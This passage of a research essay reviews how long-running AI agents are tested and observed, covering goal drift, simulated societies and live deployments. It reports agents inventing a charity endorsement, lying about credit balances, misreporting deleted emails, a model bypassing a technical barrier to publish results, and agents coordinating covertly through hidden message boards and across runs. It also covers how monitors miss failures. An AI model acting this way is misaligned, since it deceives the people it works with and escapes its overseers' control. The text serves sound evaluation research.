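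Finally, some models may be better at reminding themselves of the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to drift through action when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history, which it never did from its own. Most of these differences were again not statistically significant. But if agents can pick up drift from another agent's history, replacing an agent that has drifted may not help if the new one inherits its history. The later *Inherited Goal Drift* builds on this idea.

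Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well that the test can show little difference between them. They recommend longer and more complex tasks. Their longest runs covered just over 100,000 tokens, whereas a Vending-Bench agent outputs at least 60 million in a typical run. They also used simple agents whose history accumulated in the context, so the experiment does not test what happens when a harness repeatedly summarises an instruction.

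### The projected figures in Agent Drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes much larger claims about drift. Rath reports that detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and affects nearly half of agents by 600 interactions. Drifting systems reportedly complete 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures are not measurements, so they leave open much of the question of whether long-running teams of agents become unreliable.

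Rath's figures appear to be projections. Rath describes 847 "simulated workflows", modelled on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. Rath generated the expert labels synthetically, set the ground truth through the simulation's parameters, and labels the figures in the results tables as projected. In the methods section, Rath describes the observation windows of up to 18 months as simulated periods of equivalent length, although a few passages, including one that mentions these windows, read like fieldwork. Rath also reports p-values below 0.001, but in a simulation these show only that the chosen settings produce a difference, not that real agents behave that way.

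Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index, then compares workflows with low and high scores. The low-scoring group needed about three times as many human interventions per task, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures, so that group would tend to need more by definition. The figures for 500 or more interactions are even less reliable, because half of the simulated workflows had no more than 127 interactions.

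The index could be a useful list of things to log, such as which tools agents choose and how many messages a handoff takes. On its own it would be a poor measure of safety, because most of its parts reward an agent for behaving as it did in its first 20 interactions. An agent that found a better order for its tool calls would lose points, and one that lied to suppliers from the first day could score well. A researcher would also need a record of what the agent was supposed to do.

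### From short tests to long runs

Long runs are slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to rely on many short ones. Suppose researchers run the simulated firm's customer agent for one day, 300 separate times, and it never breaks its refund policy. If its chance of failure is p per day, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the researchers can be 95% confident that the daily failure rate is at most about 1%.

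If the failure rate is constant, an upper bound of 1% a day implies an upper bound of about 13% on the chance of at least one failure in 14 days (1 − 0.99¹⁴). To get the two-week bound down to 1%, researchers would need about 4,200 clean one-day runs or 300 clean two-week runs. Both come to about 4,200 days of simulated work, so long runs offer no advantage under this assumption.

Longer runs have an advantage when the risk changes over time. Suppose the agent's chance of failure is 0.1% on the first day and rises by one percentage point each day as exceptions pile up in its notes. There would be a 74% chance that all 300 one-day runs were clean, yet 62% of two-week runs would include a failure. No number of fresh one-day runs could reveal this, because each ends before the notes accumulate. Clean one-day runs therefore can't put a useful limit on the risk of failure over two weeks without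 an assumption about how the risk changes.

The risk could also fall over time if most failures come from early misunderstandings that the agent then corrects, which would make 13% too pessimistic. But the goal-switching results give a reason to expect the risk to rise, at least for some models, because agents drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal.

The 1% figure also depends on the runs being varied and on researchers noticing failures. If all 300 attempts involve the same customer, they mostly show how the agent treats that customer. For a similar reason, the METR author estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If an LLM judge misses half of the failures, the same clean record is consistent with a daily failure rate of 2%, and roughly a quarter of two-week runs could fail.

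Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in the test as in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If recognising a test reduced refund failures by the same factor of about five, an agent that met a 1% limit in the test could have a failure rate of about 5% a day in use, and about half of its two-week runs could include a failure.

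Researchers can study some effects of long tasks without rerunning the whole task for each test. They could run the customer agent for a month and save its notes and history on days 1, 10 and 30, then start many copies from each saved point and give them the same new refund requests. If the copies from day 30 granted more improper refunds than those from day 1, the accumulated history would be the likely cause. Deleting the recorded exceptions from some copies' notes would show whether those exceptions were responsible.

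The researchers would need to save notes from several different months, because 300 tests from one set of notes are evidence about only one history. The method is also harder to apply to a group of agents, where each agent's history includes what the others did and may still be doing. The researchers would have to save and restart all the agents together, along with the firm's accounts, code and unread messages.

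## Simulated societies that run for days

Researchers can also put a group of agents in one simulated world for days and observe them. Unlike shorter experiments, these simulated societies have thousands of steps that depend on earlier ones, lasting records, and agents that can help, rob or vote against one another. In Emergence World, the best-known example of 2026, a judge model first flagged deception in one world on the tenth day. But the study reports only one run of each world, so it can't establish why the worlds turned out differently.

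### Smallville and Project Sid

*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville for two game days. Each agent stored its observations and used them to write plans and "reflections", which are broader conclusions about itself and others. A hundred people ranked interview answers from the full design and from versions with parts of the memory removed, and they found the full design's answers more believable. The researchers also planted two pieces of news, a party and a candidacy for mayor, and tracked how they spread. They counted an agent as having heard the news only if it said it had and its memory contained the conversation where it was told. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends caution about claims of emergence, and one reason for caution here is that Smallville was only partly unscripted, since the party began as a planted idea.

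*Project Sid* (2024) ran groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Its 50-agent simulations lasted over four hours, or 12 days in the game. It describes how one agent's error can lead to another's. In its example, an agent asked for a pickaxe replies "Sure thing!" while its separate action module sends it exploring, and the other agent then tries to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. Both projects mainly measured how lifelike or advanced a society became, rather than how often agents harmed one another.

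### How Emergence World works

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations and ten agents. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and access to over 120 tools. About 30 of these are always available. Others appear only when they seem relevant or when the agent is in the right place, such as the library for research. The software enforces these limits, so agents cannot get around them by arguing.

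Each agent has three kinds of memory: a dated record of events, a diary of its own summaries, and a file on its relationship with each of the other agents. The agents also receive real weather and news.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits to one another or steal them. Agents vote on changes to the world as well, and if a proposal gets 70% support, a language model acting as administrator carries it out by amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing an agent.

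The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, yet the agents have tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas, but some of their instructions favour the harmful choice. Agents must maintain their influence, and the prompt lists punching as one way to gain it, then adds that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. Crimes in this world are therefore partly a response to conflicting instructions, which makes them weaker evidence that a model is prone to harm.

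### What happened in the five worlds

Four of the worlds each ran ten copies of a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The crime totals below count successful punches, thefts and arson. They come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the developer's own web page about the study.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
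|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died within about four days) | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within seven days) | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most active, close to 55% in favour |

The two crimes in the GPT-5-mini world aren't a sign of safety, because its agents did too little even to keep themselves alive. The 98% approval in the Claude world may also overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer supported it, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. Up to three agents could have opposed each one without voting.

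Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports the developers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That doesn't fit the Grok world, where an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start. Anchor immediately hit back, and just over an hour later a third agent, Flora, stole Anchor's credits.

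### Lies that the crime count missed

The Claude world had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed cases of deception, at 18. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Each agent's prompt states its current balance, so the agents probably had not forgotten it.

To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds. They then checked every action it flagged for deception against the credit ledger, the voting records and the action log.

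| World | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 39 of the 81 flagged cases proved to be ordinary deception. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of crimes. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the judge labelled this a fabrication although the logs recorded both acts. A developer who trusted the judge would have penalised an agent for reporting misconduct.

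The audit does not show that Claude was the least honest model. The judge counted a lie told to five agents as five cases, and the 29 flags in the Claude world came from only about six episodes. Claude's lies were also mostly about credit balances, which can be checked against the ledger, while many of the other flags were about stories with no record to check. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were real lies, its total would be 21. The Grok world had four confirmed cases in about four days, roughly the same daily rate as the Claude world.

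The checks removed false alarms but could not recover lies that the judge missed. The judge received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, and technical failures left a few batches unexamined. For lies about money, researchers could avoid this problem by extracting every statement about a balance and comparing it with the ledger.

The judge's findings on bribery were similarly misleading. In the Grok world, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. But across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades, one of which the recipient later refunded, and no completed bribes. As with "collusion on paper" in *Colosseum*, counting offers would greatly exaggerate how much vote-buying and bribery took place.

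### How much one run can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found that its broad outcome repeated, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. If "several" means three, the matching results are still compatible with an outcome that occurs in only 37% of runs, since such an outcome would appear in all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

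Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The company's page lists 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. One passage of the paper has Flora setting 56 fires in that world, but the breakdown lists 28. These gaps don't change the overall picture of which agents were violent, but they are a reason to ignore small differences.

The claim that the five worlds settled into distinct patterns depends partly on how the paper labels them. The paper defines "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents before the end. Three of the five worlds meet that definition, including the GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds, which the paper labels "dysfunction" and "complexity".

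All four models were cheaper versions chosen to keep costs down, and Grok ran with its reasoning mode off. Akkil and colleagues accept that the companies' flagship models might behave differently, so the results do not rank the companies.

Even the length of the study is unclear. The paper calls the 15 days "real-time" in one place and simulated in another, and its daily log covers 17 calendar dates. The simulated clock probably ran at normal speed, because the town follows New York's time and weather. But the number of actions matters more than the number of days. Kade, an agent run by Claude in both worlds, took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed one, so it had more than twice as many opportunities to misbehave there.

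### Whether the mixed world shows normative drift

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They base this on how each model's violation rate changed between its own world and the mixed one.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violation rate in its own world | Violation rate in the mixed world |
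|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 0% of actions | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Emergence AI goes further on its web page and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but adds that its findings are not causal claims about the models.

The evidence for Claude is a single episode. By day 10, Flora, which ran on Gemini in this world, had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The threat and thefts were the only violations by either Claude agent, and Kade committed no more even though it outlived most of the other agents. This looks more like retaliation than a new norm, because a new norm should also have changed how Kade treated agents that had not harmed it. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so we don't know whether it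 would have retaliated there too.

Gemini's change is small compared with the differences between individual agents. In the mixed world, one Gemini agent broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions and another in 7.8%.

The tenfold fall in Grok's violation rate is the best evidence that the other agents in a world affect how an agent behaves. At the 4.6% rate from Grok's own world, the three Grok agents in the mixed world would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. However, their roles may explain part of the fall. The 4.6% rate is an average over ten roles, including Anchor and Flora, which were among the five that broke the rules on the first day and which Gemini played in the mixed world. The public logs could be used to compare only the three roles that Grok played in both worlds, which would remove this problem.

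Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they say the Claude agents in the same world were surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations.

The rates are also averages over whole runs, so they compare two settings but do not show that any agent changed gradually, which the goal-drift experiments with a trading agent tried to measure. The results suggest that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are around them, but they don't establish that norms spread from one agent to another. To test that, researchers could copy Kade with its memories into a peaceful world after day 10. If this copy stole from agents that had never harmed it, and a copy from day 1 did not, Kade had probably learned something more general than to retaliate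 against Flora.

### Whether a week would have been enough

The crime totals of the five worlds diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict how a long run will end, which would make testing much cheaper. But the worlds ran on different models, so the early differences may only reflect differences between the models. An early warning would need to predict which of several runs of the *same* model will go wrong, and one published run per world isn't enough to test that.

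A week was enough to reveal the violence in the Grok and Gemini worlds, but not the deception in the Claude world. The judge flagged no deception there for the first nine days, and its first two flags came on day 10. If six independent episodes were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates, the chance that all would fall on day 10 or later is about 1% ((8/17)⁶), so the late start probably wasn't luck. A one-week test would have recorded the Claude world as free of both crime and deception.

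The cause of the late start is unknown, but credits may have become scarcer, or the agents' own rules may have contributed. On the first day, the agents in the Claude world passed a standard that public research claims must be testable. Later, some of them deliberately spread false claims to see whether others would catch them, and the world's rules on testability rewarded these experiments. The experiments account for the 11 flags that Akkil and colleagues set aside. If the early rule did encourage the later deception, a researcher who tested the rule for only a day would have seen a sensible standard for evidence and missed the deception.

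### Simulations with more controls

Unlike Emergence World, *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, repeats its experiments, running each of its eight conditions five times. Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid, where they gather food, reproduce, give or steal energy, and leave written notes. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, but a run can last for 3,000, so a note can outlast the agent that wrote it by many generations.

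In the standard condition, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When agents could see their last 20 steps instead of only the current one, the average fell to 755. A prompt urging agents to be creative cut the average to 108, because they wrote notes and neglected to gather food. When agents could write notes but not read them, populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps, but the agents stole more energy and shared less. Each comparison changed only one feature, so we can reasonably attribute the difference to that feature, though five runs leave the size of the effect uncertain.

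Agents were more aggressive when food was plentiful. The paper attributes this to the abundance, but those agents also had the longer history, so they should be compared with the other long-history condition rather than the standard one.

*TerraLingua* can also show how rules outlast the agents that wrote them. In one run, notes from around step 2,600 ordered every agent to report to a command hub. Over the next hundred steps, other notes called for independence, and a later one, written when none of the original agents could still have been alive, threatened unauthorised collaborators with destruction.

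Deception was rare. In one case, an agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south and recorded that it wanted to keep others away. Claude models labelled the behaviour and rechecked their labels against the logs. This is a weaker check than a ledger, and the false alarms in Emergence World are a reason to treat such counts with caution. All the agents ran on the same 32-billion-parameter model and had no set goal, so the study can't compare models or measure drift from an instruction.

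*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller world with tighter controls. Five agents used energy whenever they generated text and earned it back by answering exam questions. The experimenters changed one feature at a time and used the same five random seeds throughout. When told to maximise the group's energy, agents donated some of their own to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result. When they could sabotage others using little energy, they rarely did. The runs lasted 30 simulated days, but each agent chose only one action a day. Each therefore made 30 decisions, compared with Kade's 4,122 actions, so the study provides little evidence about slow changes. The models were also small, with four to nine billion parameters.

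By contrast, *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public simulation of tens of thousands of agents. The simulation developed stable markets and a divide between rich and poor. Because the public could steer the agents, it is hard to know which behaviour came from the agents alone. The researchers used separate controlled experiments to test the agents' design.

### Adding controls to a long run

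Long simulations can reveal problems that begin late, and rules that change behaviour long after agents adopt them. Without controls, researchers can describe such a change but can't tell whether it came from the model, an agent's role, the other agents or chance, so they wouldn't know what to fix. Separating the models might help if Kade stole because of its peers, but better enforcement would be the remedy if it stole because nobody had stopped the fires.

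Emergence World already has much of what a controlled study needs. Researchers can switch off the live news and weather, add a rogue agent, and use the published prompts and logs. To test whether the fires led the Claude agents to commit more violations, they could run six pairs of mixed worlds that differ only in whether the arson tool works. If the Claude agents committed more violations in the world with arson in all six pairs, chance alone would produce that result only 1 time in 64. This would take 12 long runs instead of five and cost more.

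## Observation of agents in live use

Companies and researchers have also watched agents do real work for weeks or months, with real customers, colleagues or websites that a simulated society lacks. They have seen failures that nobody had designed a test for, including agents that found one another and coordinated without an experimenter's help. Observers can rarely tell how often such failures happen or what causes them, because they can't rerun the same month with one thing changed.

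### The AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, runs the AI Village in public. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. Every one to three weeks the agents get a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog. The Village began in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that ten agents were running for four to five hours a day by the last months of that year. Kozobarich reports that the Village has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

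An agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a shorter version and works from that. Rewriting can change what a note means. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 listed some discussion threads to avoid because the agents there were only talking to themselves in circles. When Gemini condensed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

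### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025 the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim and tried to advertise it on Reddit. Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they began to email charities. Only Heifer International gave a real answer, and it declined. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that two Heifer representatives explicitly turned the agents down, one writing to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI Digest's model-written log, *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), mentions only one refusal.

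The agents then turned the refusal into an endorsement:

1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool.
2. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof".
3. The agents recorded the supposed endorsement in memory as something to include in later emails.
4. Sonnet 4.5 wrote to other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable and that a senior director had tested it.
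5. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it worldwide.
6. By the end, agents were claiming that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

The agents found the refusal in their inbox on 29 October, and the goal ended on 31 October, so all this took about a dozen hours of running time.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection, and its memory file held both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. The influence of other agents doesn't explain everything either. In a later campaign to promote a daily puzzle game, no agent had supplied a misleading claim beforehand. Most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first, but after five or ten they began to invent things, such as teachers who used the game in class. Writing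 one persuasive email after another may be enough to make these agents exaggerate. If so, Sonnet 4.5's message mainly determined what they exaggerated in the earlier campaign.

A controlled version could separate the two causes. Researchers would start many copies of Opus 4.1 with its memory from before Sonnet 4.5's message, show the message to half of them, and have simulated charities receive the emails. Nobody appears to have tried this with the Heifer emails, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) used a similar method on agents that learn to build towers by keeping notes. One agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Otherwise identical copies with this belief removed from their notes scored significantly better at building tall towers.

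### Counting failures in a public record

Anyone can read the Village's chat logs, memory files and summaries of the agents' reasoning. Such access is rare for agents in live use, and it lets researchers count how often a behavior occurs. When Tekofsky wrote about the Heifer emails, AI Digest, reading casually, had not noticed any agent state that it meant to lie and then lie. AI Digest then searched 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases, about one in every 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and did so.

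The Heifer emails would not be among the 64 because Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive behind them. The agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns, and most contained errors or inventions. (Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.) The rate of admitted fabrication is therefore a very poor guide to the rate of false statements.

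Causes are harder to find in the logs. The Village runs one copy of each model with one memory, so, as Tekofsky points out, nobody can separate a model's habits from that copy's history. The conditions also keep changing. When AI Digest repeated its charity goal a year later with far more capable agents, the new agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the first time. People could no longer join the chat to help, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty, so the lower total doesn't mean the new agents were worse at fundraising. After the poverty campaign, AI Digest told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, which protected the public but also removed the conditions in which the false claims had appeared.

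AI Digest has run a few side experiments with more control. In a contest to win as many games as possible, agents copied one another's choice of game and scored higher. When AI Digest repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stayed with the first game it found. This comparison is much better evidence about the effect of the chat than the original logs.

### A shop run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested the idea behind Vending-Bench in a real office. For about a month, an agent called Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small self-service shop for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claudius into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

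On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then invented a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it the episode was an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. If it had saved the agent's complete state on 30 March, it could have run fifty copies from that point to see whether the episode was likely or a fluke.

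In a second phase, which lasted for months and spread to New York and London, Anthropic added an agent to make merchandise and another, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to its use of the same model as Claudius, which makes this another case of agents sharing errors.

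The shop began to make money, but the manager was not the only change. Anthropic had also installed newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and its staff had grown tired of haggling. Anthropic made its changes piecemeal, with no clean break between the phases, so their effects are hard to separate. It suspects that the business may have improved in spite of the manager. In a testbed, researchers could have run the same shop with and without the manager.

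### Two weeks of attacks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases of failure and several attacks that the agents resisted.

Many of the failures concerned authority. One agent gave a person who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another case, a researcher adopted the name of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in their existing channel but accepted the same false name in a new private channel, where it could not see its earlier suspicions. A subagent that starts with a fresh context is in much the same position. Agents also reported work they had not done. One claimed to have deleted an email containing a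 secret, but its owner then found the email still in the mailbox.

The longest case lasted at least nine days. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they went on to design a coordination protocol and set up a background task with no end date. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, at most a thousandth of what a simulated year of Vending-Bench takes, so it provides less evidence about long-running groups than its length in days suggests.

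The idea for this case came from an owner who misread a conversation between two agents. The agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, so the owner panicked and took one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. An observer who saw only the agents' messages would have reported a spontaneous loop.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures can happen, and they say they did not estimate how often. Their cases could not provide such an estimate, because several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt. People started most of the agents' actions, and the feature meant to let agents work on a schedule often broke. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to strangers than about what they do over two weeks on their own.

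### What OpenAI's tests had missed

An AI company can observe its own models in far more detail than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited number of OpenAI staff used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured.

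Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the user had told it to share its results only inside the company, and it published them outside. The user's instruction conflicted with the public benchmark's instructions, which were for entrants to publish, but the model also bypassed a technical barrier to do so. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

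OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately, and that can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

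The finding about memory supports the idea that long work itself causes drift, though OpenAI gives no figures for it. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the following weeks. That is encouraging, but the monitor that prevents such failures is also a main way of noticing them, so the record would look the same if the monitor had missed some.

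### Replaying an incident

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor.

In a replay, the model acts again, whereas a log only records what it did. Researchers rebuild the files, tools and instructions as they were before the incident, change one thing, such as the monitor, and run the model from that point. They can repeat this as often as they like, so a single incident in live use can provide the resets, comparison conditions and repeated runs that a testbed needs. Researchers also know that the situation can provoke a failure, so they don't have to guess what would cause one.

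However, the model will not always misbehave again in a replay. OpenAI notes that the model's output varies by chance and that the company could not rebuild the environments perfectly. If an unwanted action recurs in 40% of replays of an unchanged model, three replays after a fix that does nothing would all be clean 22% of the time (0.6³), whereas ten would all be clean less than 1% of the time. Anyone who uses replays to show that a model has improved should therefore run both the old and new versions many times.

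Replays also cover only failures that somebody noticed. If a monitor overlooks a certain kind of misconduct, no test built from its alerts will include it. Some incidents are hard to rebuild, especially those that involved customers, live websites or groups of agents.

Outsiders cannot reuse OpenAI's replays. The model is internal, and the environments presumably contain the company's code and its employees' accounts. OpenAI published its findings without the environments, the logs or the number of incidents, so nobody else can check how much the safeguards improved or test another company's model in the same situations. OpenAI could release copies of the environments with invented code and accounts. These would be less realistic, but other researchers could vary the conditions.

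The Village is closer to being reusable because its logs and memory files are public. But outsiders would still have to reconstruct the agents' computers and simulate the charities to replay the Heifer emails.

### Agents that found one another

In most of the controlled experiments on collusion, researchers supplied the partners or the private channel. In two of the three incidents that Anderson reviewed in August 2026, the agents were given neither. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, a group of agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and coordinated through a hidden message board they had set up. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, which means the resets between those runs were incomplete.

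In the third incident, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude subagents. Because people gave the orders, the incident is evidence that dividing a task can hide its danger, not that agents collude. Anderson does not say how long any of the incidents lasted.

OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This is the best sign so far that unprompted coordination can survive an interruption. It would be more convincing if we knew whether the agents had remembered the arrangement or thought of it again.

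The group's effect on its members is also unclear. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were doing it, and Anderson thinks the group made their misconduct worse. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. *Colosseum* avoids this problem by choosing at random which agents get a private channel, and researchers could randomize access to a message board in the same way in a sealed copy of the environment.

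OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in this way, but it is weak evidence of how readily they would do so in ordinary use.

### Whether monitoring could do most of the work

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies need to combine tests with limited, monitored deployment. It still calls testing before deployment essential. A stronger position is that companies should rely mainly on monitored deployment. A company would release an agent to a few users, watch everything it did, stop it when it went wrong and turn each incident into a new test.

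There is a good case for observing agents in live use, because real users create situations that no designer would think of. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, and both Claudius and its manager were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Tasks in live use also run for their natural length. OpenAI found that when it improved the model's results on tests built from incidents, the model behaved more safely in use, which suggests that those tests measure something real.

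Live use doesn't completely solve the problem of agents that behave better when they recognise a test. By late 2025, agents in the Village often assumed they were in training or an evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro referred to the real world as "this simulation".

The main objection is that monitoring finds many failures only after they have happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published, but other people had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries to the same benchmark cite them. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, so another company's agent had built on the unauthorised publication. This seems to have done no harm, because the results were only a better way to train a small model. If the model had published private customer data instead, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective.

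Monitoring also misses agents that nobody is watching. Linford (2026), in *Outsiders catch 3,700 agents a lab couldn't see*, relays press reports that independent researchers traced about 3,700 self-named OpenAI agents posting on a public wiki without the company's knowledge. Anderson adds that, as far as is publicly known, monitors follow one agent at a time, which fails when agents divide a harmful task between them. A monitor that looks for secret coordination may also find it where there is none. In a Village game with hidden saboteurs, DeepSeek took the untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a coded message and the group voted GPT-5 out, though Kozobarich reports that there was no message.

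How much these weaknesses matter depends on how severe and how rare the failure is. If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a week, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and its monitor stops 90% of those in time, about one failure a week still gets through. The company can tolerate an improper refund and learn from it, but even one deletion of every backup would be unacceptable. Rarer failures also take longer to appear. One that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would turn up about every ten weeks, possibly long after the company had decided that the agent was safe and released it widely.

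The company could not learn these rates from the monitor's alerts alone. Its staff would also need to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor had passed. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 1%, or about 100 sessions a week. The 1% limit is the same as for the 300 clean one-day runs. This audit would provide the base rates that live observation usually lacks, provided that the readers could recognise a failure.

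A limited release is least informative about failures that depend on the number of agents. If misconduct spreads through a shared message board or code repository, a trial with five agents may look safe, and the problem may appear only with thousands. Anderson warns that many agents in the same environment could then go wrong at once. A testbed is most useful for failures like these and for those that nobody could reverse in live use. Researchers can fill a sealed copy of the simulated software firm with agents and let them delete the backups in fifty separate runs, restoring the files after each one.

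## What it costs to build a testbed others can reuse

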